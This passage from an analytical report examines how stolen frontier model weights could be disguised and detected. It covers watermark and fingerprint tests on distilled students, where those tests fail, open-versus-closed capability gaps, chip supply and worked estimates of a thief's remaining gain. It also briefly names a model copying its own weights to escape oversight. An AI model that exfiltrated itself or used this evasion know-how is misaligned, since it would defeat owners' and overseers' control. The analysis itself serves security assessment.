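If a suspect chose green tokens 5,200 times out of 10,000, p would be exp(−8), or about 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter teacher and students with about 3 billion parameters, and tested their method on school mathematics, conversation and programming. In one mathematics test where the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older one. In the most realistic test, the student had a different architecture from the proxy and the owner could see only the student's answers. The new method caught 55 of 100 marked students without flagging any of 100 unmarked ones, and the older method caught 24.

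This is a clear improvement, but a p-value of 0.01 is still weak evidence for an accusation, and 100 unmarked students are too few to show that false alarms are rare. The students were also lightly fine-tuned existing models, not newly initialised networks.

The mark also makes the teacher less accurate. It solved about 67% of the mathematics problems in the realistic test, about 80% with a gentler mark and about 40% with the strongest one. Xu and colleagues expect an owner to mark only the answers to suspicious requests. A student would then learn from both marked and unmarked text, which makes the pattern harder to detect.

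Other marks avoid the loss of quality by leaving the probabilities alone. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude still chooses among likely words at random, but a secret key and the preceding few words replace the usual random number generator. Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content* lists every Claude model launched since August 2, 2026 as supporting marks, including through the developer interface. The company introduced them to comply with European law, not to catch student models. The marks are sparser in code and factual text, where there is often only one right word.

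Chang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed a better way to find marks of this kind in a student, called WM-Basin. It works from the suspect's answers alone:

1. A small model calculates how its own weights would have to change to make it more likely to write what the suspect wrote.
2. The method removes the parts of that change that are common to unmarked models, such as those that come from the subject matter.
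3. It compares the rest with the same calculation for text from the teacher, marked with the owner's real key or with one of 999 decoys. If the real key gives the closest match of all 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of 1,200 students taught mathematics by a marked teacher, while the best earlier method detected 29%. In a harder setting, where the mark at each point depended on the previous three tokens instead of one, WM-Basin detected 45% and the earlier method about 1%. Most of the students WM-Basin missed had learned little mathematics.

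The method works well only on the subject the student learned from its teacher. In another test, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected every student when the test problems resembled those in the student's training, but only 5% of students on programming and 1% on general conversation. It also needs most of the student's training text to carry the mark. In the harder setting, it did no better than chance when the marked share was 10% or less. Some kinds of later training made the mark undetectable by WM-Basin, although a test that used the student's weights could usually still find it.

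Like other text watermarks, all of these marks come from the owner's service, not the weights. A stolen copy therefore produces unmarked text, and a student model trained on that text won't learn the marks.

Chang and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation as a control. They trained 50 students on unmarked text from the same teacher, and WM-Basin correctly flagged none of them. An owner who relies on these marks can therefore catch customers who distil the service, but not a thief who distils the weights.

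### Marks built into the weights

A thief who steals the weights also takes any mark embedded in them. But if the thief trains a student on the stolen model's output, the mark may not carry over, because the student copies only what appears in the text or probabilities it learns from. The table below shows what should happen to each kind of signal in this case. All rows except the first and last are inferences from how the marks work.

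| Signal | Where it is | Does the thief's text contain it? | Does the student inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern added while choosing tokens | The owner's service | No | No |
| Code hidden in a layer's numbers | Weights | No | No |
| Secret prompt with a prearranged reply | Weights | Only if the prompt comes up | Probably not |
| Statistical habit trained into the model | Weights | Yes | Possibly |
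| The teacher's ordinary preferences | Weights | Yes | Partly |

A new network has none of the numbers in which Brown and colleagues hid their 128-bit code. Fingerprints that rely on secret prompts are little more likely to survive distillation, because the student learns the reply only if it is trained on the prompt or something very close to it. Those that use ordinary English prompts, like those of Nasery and colleagues, are slightly more likely to survive than those that use gibberish, because the teacher's slightly unusual preference could show in its probabilities on similar text.

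A statistical pattern trained into the weights is the most promising of these for an owner. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, student models trained on marked text learned to produce it without special software running alongside them, which shows that weights can hold such a pattern. An owner could in principle train the same pattern into its own model before any theft. The thief's copy would then produce marked text on any machine, and its output probabilities would carry the pattern too.

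The pattern is much less certain to last through a second round of learning. It was already faint in the first generation of students and would be fainter in the next. The owner would also have to accept a small change in its product's behaviour. None of the experiments with these marks tested a thief distilling a marked model into a new network, so an analyst shouldn't yet count on the marks to raise the cost of distillation.

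### Recognising a student by its behaviour

An owner who added no mark to its model can still look for signs that a suspect model learned from it. Huang and colleagues developed a test for this, DistillTrace, which relies on the fact that a teacher model tends to assign unusually high probability to its student's answers.

The suspect answers 200 questions on the subject it may have learned from the teacher. The owner then runs the teacher on those answers and scores each token as ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the teacher assigns to it. A token with a probability of 90% scores 2.2, and one with 50% scores zero. Any model's answers to easy questions would score high, so four unrelated models answer the same questions and the owner subtracts their average score. A standard statistical test then shows whether the remaining differences are positive more often, and by more, than chance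 would explain.

On the 64 student models that the weight-level checks couldn't recognise, DistillTrace had an AUC of 0.85 and detected 33% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Querying the suspect model cost less than a dollar. The detection rate was only 10% to 19% when the suspect's operator changed the system prompt, let the model look up documents or used different token-sampling settings.

The test doesn't depend on the owner's software, so it should in principle work on a thief's student as well as on a customer's. But a positive result would show only that the suspect learned from the teacher, not that anyone had stolen the teacher's weights. The test is better suited to checking a few suspects than to searching for unknown ones. If a sweep of 10,000 models included ten students, the test would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about 100 other models.

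In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) describe a preliminary test that was much more accurate in a much narrower experiment. They trained two sets of shadow models for comparison, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other only on reference answers. They measured how well the suspect predicted the teacher's reasoning and checked which set's results it resembled. The test caught every student at a significance level of 0.02, which allows one false alarm in 50.

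All the suspects were versions of Llama-3.2-3B and the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, so the result may not carry over to other pairs. The test also appears to need the suspect's probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. The shadow models must also be representative of the suspect. Such models are cheap to produce when the suspect is a small model with some fine-tuning. But if the suspect were a frontier model trained from scratch, and smaller shadow models didn't represent it well, the owner would have to pay for several training runs as large as the thief's.

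## Estimating the lead the theft was meant to buy

Laundering a frontier model costs from a few thousand dollars to more than $100 million, depending on the method. Whether a thief would pay that depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best model the thief could otherwise use. A thief who already has a model nearly as good gains little from the theft, however much the owner spent on training.

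The thief's gain is easiest to measure in time, as the number of months it would have taken to get an equally capable model without the theft. An analyst can compare this lead directly with the months spent on laundering, without having to put a price on benefits such as a successful intelligence operation.

Thieves differ in which model they would use if they didn't steal one. A state with no AI industry would download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. A Chinese AI company would use its own latest model, which may be better than any it has published. A business that can open an account with the stolen model's owner could use that same model, so theft would give it privacy and freedom from the owner's rules but no lead in ability.

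### How far behind the open models are

The usual way to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models is to take an open-weight model's test score and find the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

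The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its launch, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

A thief, though, wants to know how long an open model will take to match the stolen one. Claude Fable 5.2, which led the index in December with a score of 368, came out in early November. If open developers take 64 to 175 days to match it, as in Raschka's examples, they will do so between mid-January and early May 2027. Someone who stole the model on December 3 would then have a lead of six weeks to five months.

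Most other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of the same index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, a US government testing centre, both tested GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

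| Measurement | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | General | 4 to 6 months |
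| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | General | 8 to 10 months |

Open models may not lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than in other areas. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, so its lag was smaller in cybersecurity. AISI gives a range because it used two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 did as well as a February model on narrow tasks, but only as well as a November one on long exercises that simulate attacks on whole networks. The longer lag is the more relevant estimate for an analyst worried about long intrusions.

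The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that most published estimates of the lead are too low. Developers can tune their models for a public test, and its questions can leak into training data. The figures in *How far behind are open models?* may be out of date, but this problem probably still affects comparisons that use public tests.

At least one measure shows almost no gap. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis index gave Kimi 55 points at launch. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 all had 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. By that measure, anyone who stole GPT-6 Astra that day could have downloaded a model at least as capable for free twelve days later.

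### Models the owner hasn't released

All of these gaps start on the day the public could first use the closed model. A thief inside the owner's network can take a model before then, which makes the lead longer:

lead = months until the owner would have released the model + months until an open model matches it

The first term can be small. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, and released it to the public two weeks later. But OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, almost four months later. Adding four months to a three-month public gap more than doubles the lead.

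Some internal models are never released. Stealing one gives a thief a lead until another developer releases a model as good, but outsiders can't measure that lead because they have no scores for the stolen model. This is probably the largest source of error in any estimate of a thief's gain.

### Turning lost ability into months

To subtract any ability lost in laundering from the lead, an analyst needs an exchange rate between ability and time. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so

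months lost = 12 × points lost / 14

and one point is worth about 26 days.

This rate doesn't fit Epoch AI's figure for open models. The average gap since January 2026 was 8 points, which the formula converts to nearly seven months, but the measured lag was four months. One likely reason is that progress has sped up. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154 in December 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 eleven months later, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe as above the earlier trend. That is about 22 points a year, a rate at which an 8-point gap equals 4.4 months. A rate taken from two models is rough, so it is best to calculate with both this rate and the earlier one.

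The way researchers measure the lag could also explain part of the difference. Closed models' scores rise in jumps. If the best closed score goes from 150 to 154, an open model that scores 151 is matched to the date of the 154-point model, even though it scores three points lower. Its lag then looks shorter than it would if closed models had improved smoothly.

Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's smaller models give some idea of what a loss of ability is worth:

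| Difference | Points | Months at 14 points a year | Months at 22 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini | 7.4 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| Average gap between the best closed and open models | 8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |

Mini models resemble what a thief might get by distilling stolen weights into a smaller network. The drop from GPT-5.4 to its mini version is almost as large as the average gap between closed and open models. A thief who lost that much would have a model barely better than an open one.

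Percentages from single tests can't be translated this way. A converted model that keeps 97% of its score on short tests could have lost one index point or ten. The analyst has to run the disguised model on the same benchmarks as the index, or find two known models that differ by a similar amount on similar tests.

Even then, small losses are hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155 to 166, which is wider than the gap between open and closed models. Testing the original and the disguised copy on the same questions should be more precise, and a thief can do that privately.

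The number of months of lead that each index point represents also depends on the skill. Mantell and Stewart report that on the cybersecurity version of the index, the best open model scored 160 in October and the best closed models scored 171. If that 11-point gap represents six to seven months, cybersecurity scores have been rising by about 20 points a year.

### What thieves might want

How to measure the lead depends on what the thief plans to do with the model. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* gives a short list of motives to start from. The table adds what a thief with each motive would use without the stolen model.

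| Aim | Alternative to stealing | Lead to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Private use in AI research | The thief's own best model, or an open one | General ability, plus the time before release |
| Cyber operations or weapons work, with safeguards removed | An open model with safeguards removed | The specific skill |
| Sale to another state | Whatever the buyer could use | The buyer's lead, not the seller's |
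| A public product | The thief's own model, or an open one | General ability at a given price |
| Publishing the weights on principle | Existing open models | The gap for everyone who downloads it |

Banerjee also lists theft by the model itself, which might copy its own weights to a computer its developer doesn't control. That would be a way to escape oversight, so its benefit isn't well measured in months of lead.

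A thief planning cyber operations can already get a capable hacking model with few restrictions by using an open one, so stolen weights add only the stolen model's extra ability. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. CAISI found that the safeguards on its predecessor, GLM-5.2, allow help with developing such attacks.

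### Whether stolen weights are worth much

Banerjee thinks the market value of stolen weights is probably small. A state such as Russia couldn't sell access as cheaply as OpenAI does, because it has fewer chips and nothing like OpenAI's economies of scale. If the stolen model were better than anything on sale, he expects the owner would release its own best model and win the customers back. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but he doubts they are worth that when open models are only a couple of months behind.

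The argument about scale is convincing for Russia but less so for a Chinese company that already has data centres and customers, which could put the stolen model into an existing product at little extra cost. The argument about open models applies to everyone. If a buyer paid $100 million for a 93-day lead, each day of delay before it could use the model would waste about $1.1 million.

Banerjee adds that a thief may get only one chance, because the victim would tighten its security afterwards. A patient thief might therefore pass up a model with a three-month lead and wait for a more important one.

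He makes one large exception, for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. His example is a future OpenAI model that makes the company's research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own research and might overtake the owner. This gain would last longer than a lead in the market, because by the time everyone else had an equally good model, the thief would have used the stolen one to build something better.

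The size of the gain depends heavily on the alternative, since an open model would also speed up research to some extent. In simple form:

extra months of progress = months of use × (speed-up from the stolen model − speed-up from the alternative)

A speed-up of 1 means no change. Suppose the thief uses the stolen model for four months before an equal one is available elsewhere. If the stolen model gives a speed-up of 5 and the alternative doesn't help at all, the thief gains 16 months of progress. If the alternative already gives a speed-up of 4, the gain is four months. These inputs are invented, but they show that the two sides differ over how much more useful the next model will be to researchers than the last. Someone who expects a small improvement should agree with Banerjee about the market value and apply that view to research too. Someone who expects a sudden jump should treat an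 unreleased model as worth far more than any sale price.

### Why chips limit the gain

Stolen weights do nothing until the thief runs them, and the number of copies the thief can run depends on how many chips it has. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assumes that theft will succeed. He expects American companies' security to be too weak to protect the first models that make AI research ten times as fast, and probably the later ones that would outperform top human experts. He thinks the United States would steal Chinese models too if China were ahead.

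Greenblatt names three things that would separate two sides with the same models: how many chips each side has, how quickly it adapts to a stolen model, and how well it uses that model. He considers chips the most important, because the AI systems themselves could speed up the other two. He therefore concludes that export controls need to cover the chips that run models, not only those suited to large training runs.

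Laundering adds to the adaptation time in this picture, and it also takes chips away from useful work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reaches a similar conclusion using estimates of chip supply. In its scenario of AI development through 2028, China steals both finished weights and secret methods but stays three to six months behind. The group estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and it expected little change through 2027. It assumed that China would concentrate 10% of the world's total in one national project, compared with 15% to 20% for the leading American company.

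Newer figures suggest that China's position is weaker. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. If China put the same two thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have a little under 7% of the world's total, and the leading American company would have two to three times as much. Counting chips by location leaves out those Chinese companies rent abroad, so the real difference may be smaller.

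A thief with fewer chips would also get less out of a stolen research model, because AI research requires chips for experiments. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, multiplying the supply of top research talent by 1,000 makes progress only 25 times as fast. Banerjee's estimate of a fivefold speed-up is for an owner with OpenAI's chips. A thief with a third as many could run fewer copies of the stolen model and would have fewer chips for testing the copies' ideas, so the speed-up would probably be well under fivefold.

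How much this limits a thief depends on what the thief wants to do. Serving millions of customers or automating AI research takes enormous numbers of chips. But the Firefox attacks cost $1,000 each, so a thief interested in a few valuable targets could use most of a stolen model's ability with a modest cluster.

### Stealing methods instead of weights

A thief who can steal the weights may also be able to steal the owner's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a nearly threefold saving per year. A thief who was a year behind in methods and stole all of the missing ones could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the compute, and would make the same saving on the next model.

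Stolen weights lose their value as soon as an equal model is available, but stolen methods stay useful until the thief would have discovered or learned them anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think stealing methods could save an adversary years. They also consider methods harder to protect than weights, because methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a single remark at a conference can reveal one.

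The AI Futures Project agrees that methods leak but draws a different conclusion. It argues that the leading companies stay within about a year of each other because companies constantly learn one another's methods by hiring each other's researchers, reading papers and studying released models. If so, a thief gains less from stealing methods, since the thief would soon learn most of them anyway. Both views can be right if ordinary methods leak quickly and a few important ones don't.

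If the thief stole training methods instead of weights and used them to train a model from scratch, the thief would not need to spend anything on disguising it. The model would contain none of the owner's weights, so there would be no fingerprint to remove.

### Paying for answers as a rival to theft

Distillation through paid access is an alternative to theft. It requires no break-in and works on any model the owner sells access to. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that it bypasses all the security developers have paid for to guard their weights.

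In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distillation, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that the Chinese government probably knew, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They allege that Moonshot used a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They believe distillation saves the companies a good deal of time and money, and they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

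Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September. The agencies may mean later versions of V3, such as the one from December 2025, but then their dates for the copying are wrong. The models that Moonshot allegedly copied also include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory's finer details, though they don't show that the main accusation is false.

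Anthropic reported 28.8 million queries from accounts it linked to Alibaba. It had earlier attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together. Researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by CNAS, estimated that those exchanges totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, the Alibaba-linked queries would total 270 to 720 billion tokens.

Buying that much text is affordable. Willison's price comparison implies that Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens. At that rate, the Alibaba-linked volume would cost between $5 million and $14 million, which is roughly the budget of an OC4 break-in. Shared subscriptions would reduce the bill.

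Some of this traffic may not have been distillation. The accounts often belong to resellers that mix requests from many customers, and according to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for ordinary programming. CNAS exaggerates slightly in saying that each company's share exceeded the data used to teach R1 by orders of magnitude. Split evenly among the three companies, Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens each, which is 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that CNAS gives for R1.

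How much the companies gained is much less certain than how much they collected. CNAS argues that competitive firms wouldn't spend so much effort on something that didn't work, and quotes a researcher at Fudan University who said Chinese companies must end "their reliance on shortcuts". This evidence is suggestive at best. CNAS acknowledges that a direct test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It also says that Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, which could result from distillation but could equally reflect their developers' choice to focus on those subjects. The accusations also come from the companies' American competitors and from a rival government.

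A thief can copy unreleased models and doesn't risk receiving the subtly altered answers that the agencies recommend owners give to suspicious requests. But a customer can use the model as more than a source of text. CNAS describes companies using American models to clean their training data and to grade their own models' work during reinforcement learning, which could partly replace the practice tasks and graders that a stolen file doesn't contain. Customers can also switch to new models when they are released, while a thief would have to break in again. When Anthropic launched a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

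The measured gap of three or four months between American and Chinese models already reflects whatever Chinese developers learned from American models through distillation, so an analyst shouldn't subtract that benefit separately. If American companies managed to stop distillation, the gap would probably widen, which would make stolen weights more valuable and give a thief more reason to pay for disguising them.

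## Subtracting the cost from the gain, with worked numbers

Disguising a stolen model delays its use and probably makes it somewhat worse. An analyst can express both losses in months and subtract them from the thief's lead. The numbers below illustrate the method and aren't forecasts, because several inputs are guesses.

### Two formulas for the gain that remains

Let L be the lead, T the delay that laundering causes, and q the lost ability, all in months. T runs from the theft to the day the disguised model goes into use. If the disguised model is q months less advanced than the original, an alternative will match it q months sooner.

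Suppose first that the stolen model gives the same advantage every day until an alternative matches it. This roughly describes a model that can do one valuable task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, which no other available model can do. Without laundering the thief has the advantage for L months. With laundering it begins at month T and ends at month L − q, so it lasts L − T − q months, and

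share of the gain left = (L − T − q) / L

In a race between products, the advantage is more likely to shrink steadily. On the day of the theft the model is L months ahead of the alternative, a month later it is L − 1 months ahead, and after L months it is level. Plotted against time, this advantage forms a triangle L months high and L months long, with an area of L²/2. The disguised model starts at month T, when it is only L − T − q months ahead, and it stays ahead for that many months. Its triangle has an area of (L − T − q)²/2. Dividing the second area by the first gives

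share of the gain left = ((L − T − q) / L)²

Both formulas give zero when T + q reaches L. To keep half of the gain, a thief needs a lead of 2(T + q) if the advantage is constant, or about 3.4(T + q) if it shrinks.

### How long each route takes

The stolen model in these examples took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't exceed that level. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would need 146 days to repeat the training. The table uses the costs already worked out for the three routes, rounded to simple percentages.

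| Route | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | On 20,000 H100s | On 2,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the stolen weights | 30% | 44 days | 14 months |
| Conversion to another architecture | 1% | 1.5 days | 15 days |
| Distillation into a new network, sixfold saving | 17% | 24 days | 8 months |
| The same, with the cost of running the teacher | 22% | 33 days | 11 months |
| Distillation into a new network, threefold saving | 33% | 49 days | 16 months |
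| The same, with the cost of running the teacher | 44% | 65 days | 21 months |

The 30% figure is close to the extra training Qwen2.5-Coder received, so it is enough for one serious attempt to evade AWM. The 1% figure for conversion is near the top of the published range.

These times don't include preparing text or testing the result, though a thief could do some of the preparation before the break-in. Epoch AI assumes that a company copying a rival's methods needs about three months for a new training run, which would by itself use up a three-month lead.

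### A state service that uses the model in secret

An intelligence service runs the stolen model in its own data centre for its own staff, so it faces no fingerprint check. T and q are therefore both zero, and the service keeps 100% of the gain under either formula.

The costs to a service under export controls are those of running the model. The hypothetical frontier model has 1,000 billion parameters, or about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy fits on 16 chips, or two standard servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling to China, lists an alleged deal for about 2,000 chips with a resale value of $103 million, or about $50,000 each. At that price, the service could buy the 16 chips for about $800,000.

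The service would have to pay to disguise the weights only if its situation changed, for instance if it gave the model to a company that sells products abroad, or if its government agreed to let inspectors examine its data centres.

### A large laboratory that releases a product

A large AI company wants to sell the stolen model as its own. It retrains the weights on 20,000 H100s, so T is 44 days, or 1.4 months. Suppose it repairs most of the damage and loses half a month of ability, so q is 0.5.

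With a lead of 3 months, about the gap Raschka measured between the best open model and the closed ones, L − T − q is 1.1 months. The company keeps 1.1/3, or 37%, of a constant advantage and 13% of a shrinking one. With a lead of 6.5 months, the middle of Barry's range for cybersecurity, it keeps 4.6/6.5, or 71%, of a constant advantage and 50% of a shrinking one. Making the lead a little more than twice as long therefore nearly quadruples the share of a shrinking advantage that the company keeps.

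The other routes give different results with the same 20,000 chips and the same q. Each cell of the table gives the result for a constant advantage first, then for a shrinking one.

| Route | T, months | Left of a 3-month lead | Left of a 6.5-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 0.05 | 82%, 67% | 92%, 84% |
| Distillation, sixfold saving | 1.1 | 47%, 22% | 75%, 57% |
| Retraining | 1.4 | 37%, 13% | 71%, 50% |
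| Distillation, threefold saving | 2.1 | 13%, 2% | 60%, 36% |
| Distillation, threefold saving in pretraining only | 4.2 | 0%, 0% | 28%, 8% |

Conversion leaves most of the original weights in place for a check such as AWM to compare, so it is a weaker choice than it looks. If the company expects that kind of check, only distillation is likely to help, and with a three-month lead the company would keep between 0% and 47% of the gain.

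Half a month of lost ability is also an optimistic estimate. At the two rates of progress measured on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, 14 and 22 points a year, it equals 0.6 to 0.9 points. Losing the skills a model learns after pretraining could set the thief back much further. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Later training therefore seems to account for most of the 10-point rise. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as one on Epoch AI's, those 10 points equal 5.5 to 8.6 months of progress.

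A company that lost even a tenth of such a rise would have a q of 0.5 to 0.9 months. Losing a third would set it back 1.8 to 2.9 months, which together with the retraining delay would wipe out a three-month lead. The company can use the undamaged original as a teacher, so it may well avoid losses that large, but the repair would take time that the 1.4 months don't include.

### A small buyer with 2,000 chips

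If a smaller company with 2,000 H100s bought the stolen file, retraining would take it 439 days, or more than 14 months. That is longer than any measured gap between open and closed models, so by the time it finished, the company could have downloaded an equally good model for free. Distillation into a new network would take 11 to 21 months and would not be worthwhile for the same reason.

Two thousand chips is a lot for a buyer who depends on the grey market. Epoch AI's smuggling study cites a vendor whose customers usually ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. With 250 chips, retraining would take nearly ten years, and even conversion would take about four months.

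Conversion would take the buyer with 2,000 chips only 15 days. With q at 0.5, the buyer would keep 67% of a constant three-month lead and 44% of a shrinking one, but a weight-level check might find the original. The buyer could also use the stolen model to teach an open model it already has. Four billion tokens of teaching would take about an hour by the FLOP count, and somewhat longer in practice. This would be worthwhile only if the student came close to its teacher. On a three-month lead, a student 3.5 to 5.5 index points short of its teacher is no better than the open model the buyer could have used anyway.

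More chips would solve the buyer's problem, but more money might not secure them. Retraining takes 21 million chip-hours, which costs $42 million at $2 an hour, whether the buyer uses 2,000 chips for 14 months or 20,000 for 44 days. A buyer who could rent the larger cluster for six weeks would be in the same position as the large laboratory, but would struggle to find a cloud company that will rent out that many chips at short notice without asking what they are for.

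### Whether thieves have that many chips

China is the best-studied case. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing power of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres. It estimates that the site runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Even the low end is nearly twice the 20,000 H100s in the example.

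A 910C delivers about 76% of an H100's performance, so a laboratory would need around 26,000 of them to replace 20,000 H100s. That is about 3% of the 907,000 that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of the whole site at $6.4 billion, so a quarter of it would cost about $1.6 billion. No company would build such a cluster just to disguise a model, but one that already had it would pay only for the time used.

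Huawei probably serves many customers from the site, so no single laboratory should expect to use all of it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China uses the equivalent of about 128,000 H100s for training, shared among five major laboratories, ten smaller ones and five state or military-linked groups. Twenty thousand would be 16% of that, which is plausible for one of the major laboratories and unlikely for most of the others.

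ChinaTalk acknowledges that its figures are rough. It estimates that all AI chips in China amount to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.9 million to 5.6 million depending on how many of the chips are working at a time. Epoch AI's smuggling study has a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025. The study says this would be about a third of China's computing power, which implies a total of about 2 million.

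Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reports about 1 million H100-equivalents of this remote access in 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That may now be too high, because Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that in November Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation all at once.

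Counting chips by their peak speed probably overstates the computing power of a thief who relies on Huawei. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. If utilisation were 20% instead of 40%, retraining on the equivalent of 20,000 H100s would take 88 days. The large laboratory would then keep none of a three-month lead, and 48% or 23% of a 6.5-month lead.

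### The research the chips would have done

Epoch AI finds that most computing at AI companies goes into experiments, and that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Laundering would therefore mostly take computing away from research.

A simple upper estimate of the loss assumes that research progress is proportional to the number of chips available. If a laboratory with 81,000 H100s diverts 20,000 of them for 44 days, it loses a quarter of its research for that time, or about 11 days of progress. If a day of lost research counts as a day of lost lead, the remaining share of a constant three-month advantage falls from 37% to about 25%.

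The laboratory would do better to stop everything else and use all 81,000 chips. Retraining would then take 11 days and displace the same amount of research, but the product would come out a month earlier. After subtracting the lost research, the laboratory would keep about 60% of the gain. It might not be able to stop everything, though, because some of those chips would be serving paying customers.

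The loss could be smaller. ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese training clusters train models for only about four months a year and otherwise sit idle or serve users. It estimates that all of China spends 298 million chip-hours on training each year, and retraining would use about 7% of that. A thief who could fit the retraining into idle months would lose little research, but would have to wait for those months while the lead shrank.

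### Using the original while the disguised copy trains

The formulas assume that the thief gets nothing from the stolen model until the disguise is ready. But the thief can use the undisguised model internally from the first day, for example to write code or run experiments, and needs only 16 chips to run each copy.

Let p be the value of private use as a fraction of the full advantage. During the delay, the laboratory gains p × T months of a constant advantage, so

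share left = (L − T − q + p × T) / L

If private use during laundering is worth half as much as full use, the thief keeps 60% of the value of a three-month lead instead of 37%. If the advantage shrinks over time, the share rises from 13% to 49%. This increase is larger because a shrinking advantage is greatest at the start, so the first 1.4 months, which laundering would otherwise waste, hold 72% of the lead's total value. With a 6.5-month lead, private use raises the share to 82%, or to 69% if the advantage shrinks.

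The right value of p depends on the thief's business. A company that wanted the model mainly to speed up its own research might set p near 1, and disguising the weights would then cost it little besides chips. A company that only wanted to sell access would set p near zero. The thief can also keep using the better original in private after the disguised version goes on sale, so q applies only to the product.

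### Disguises that fail

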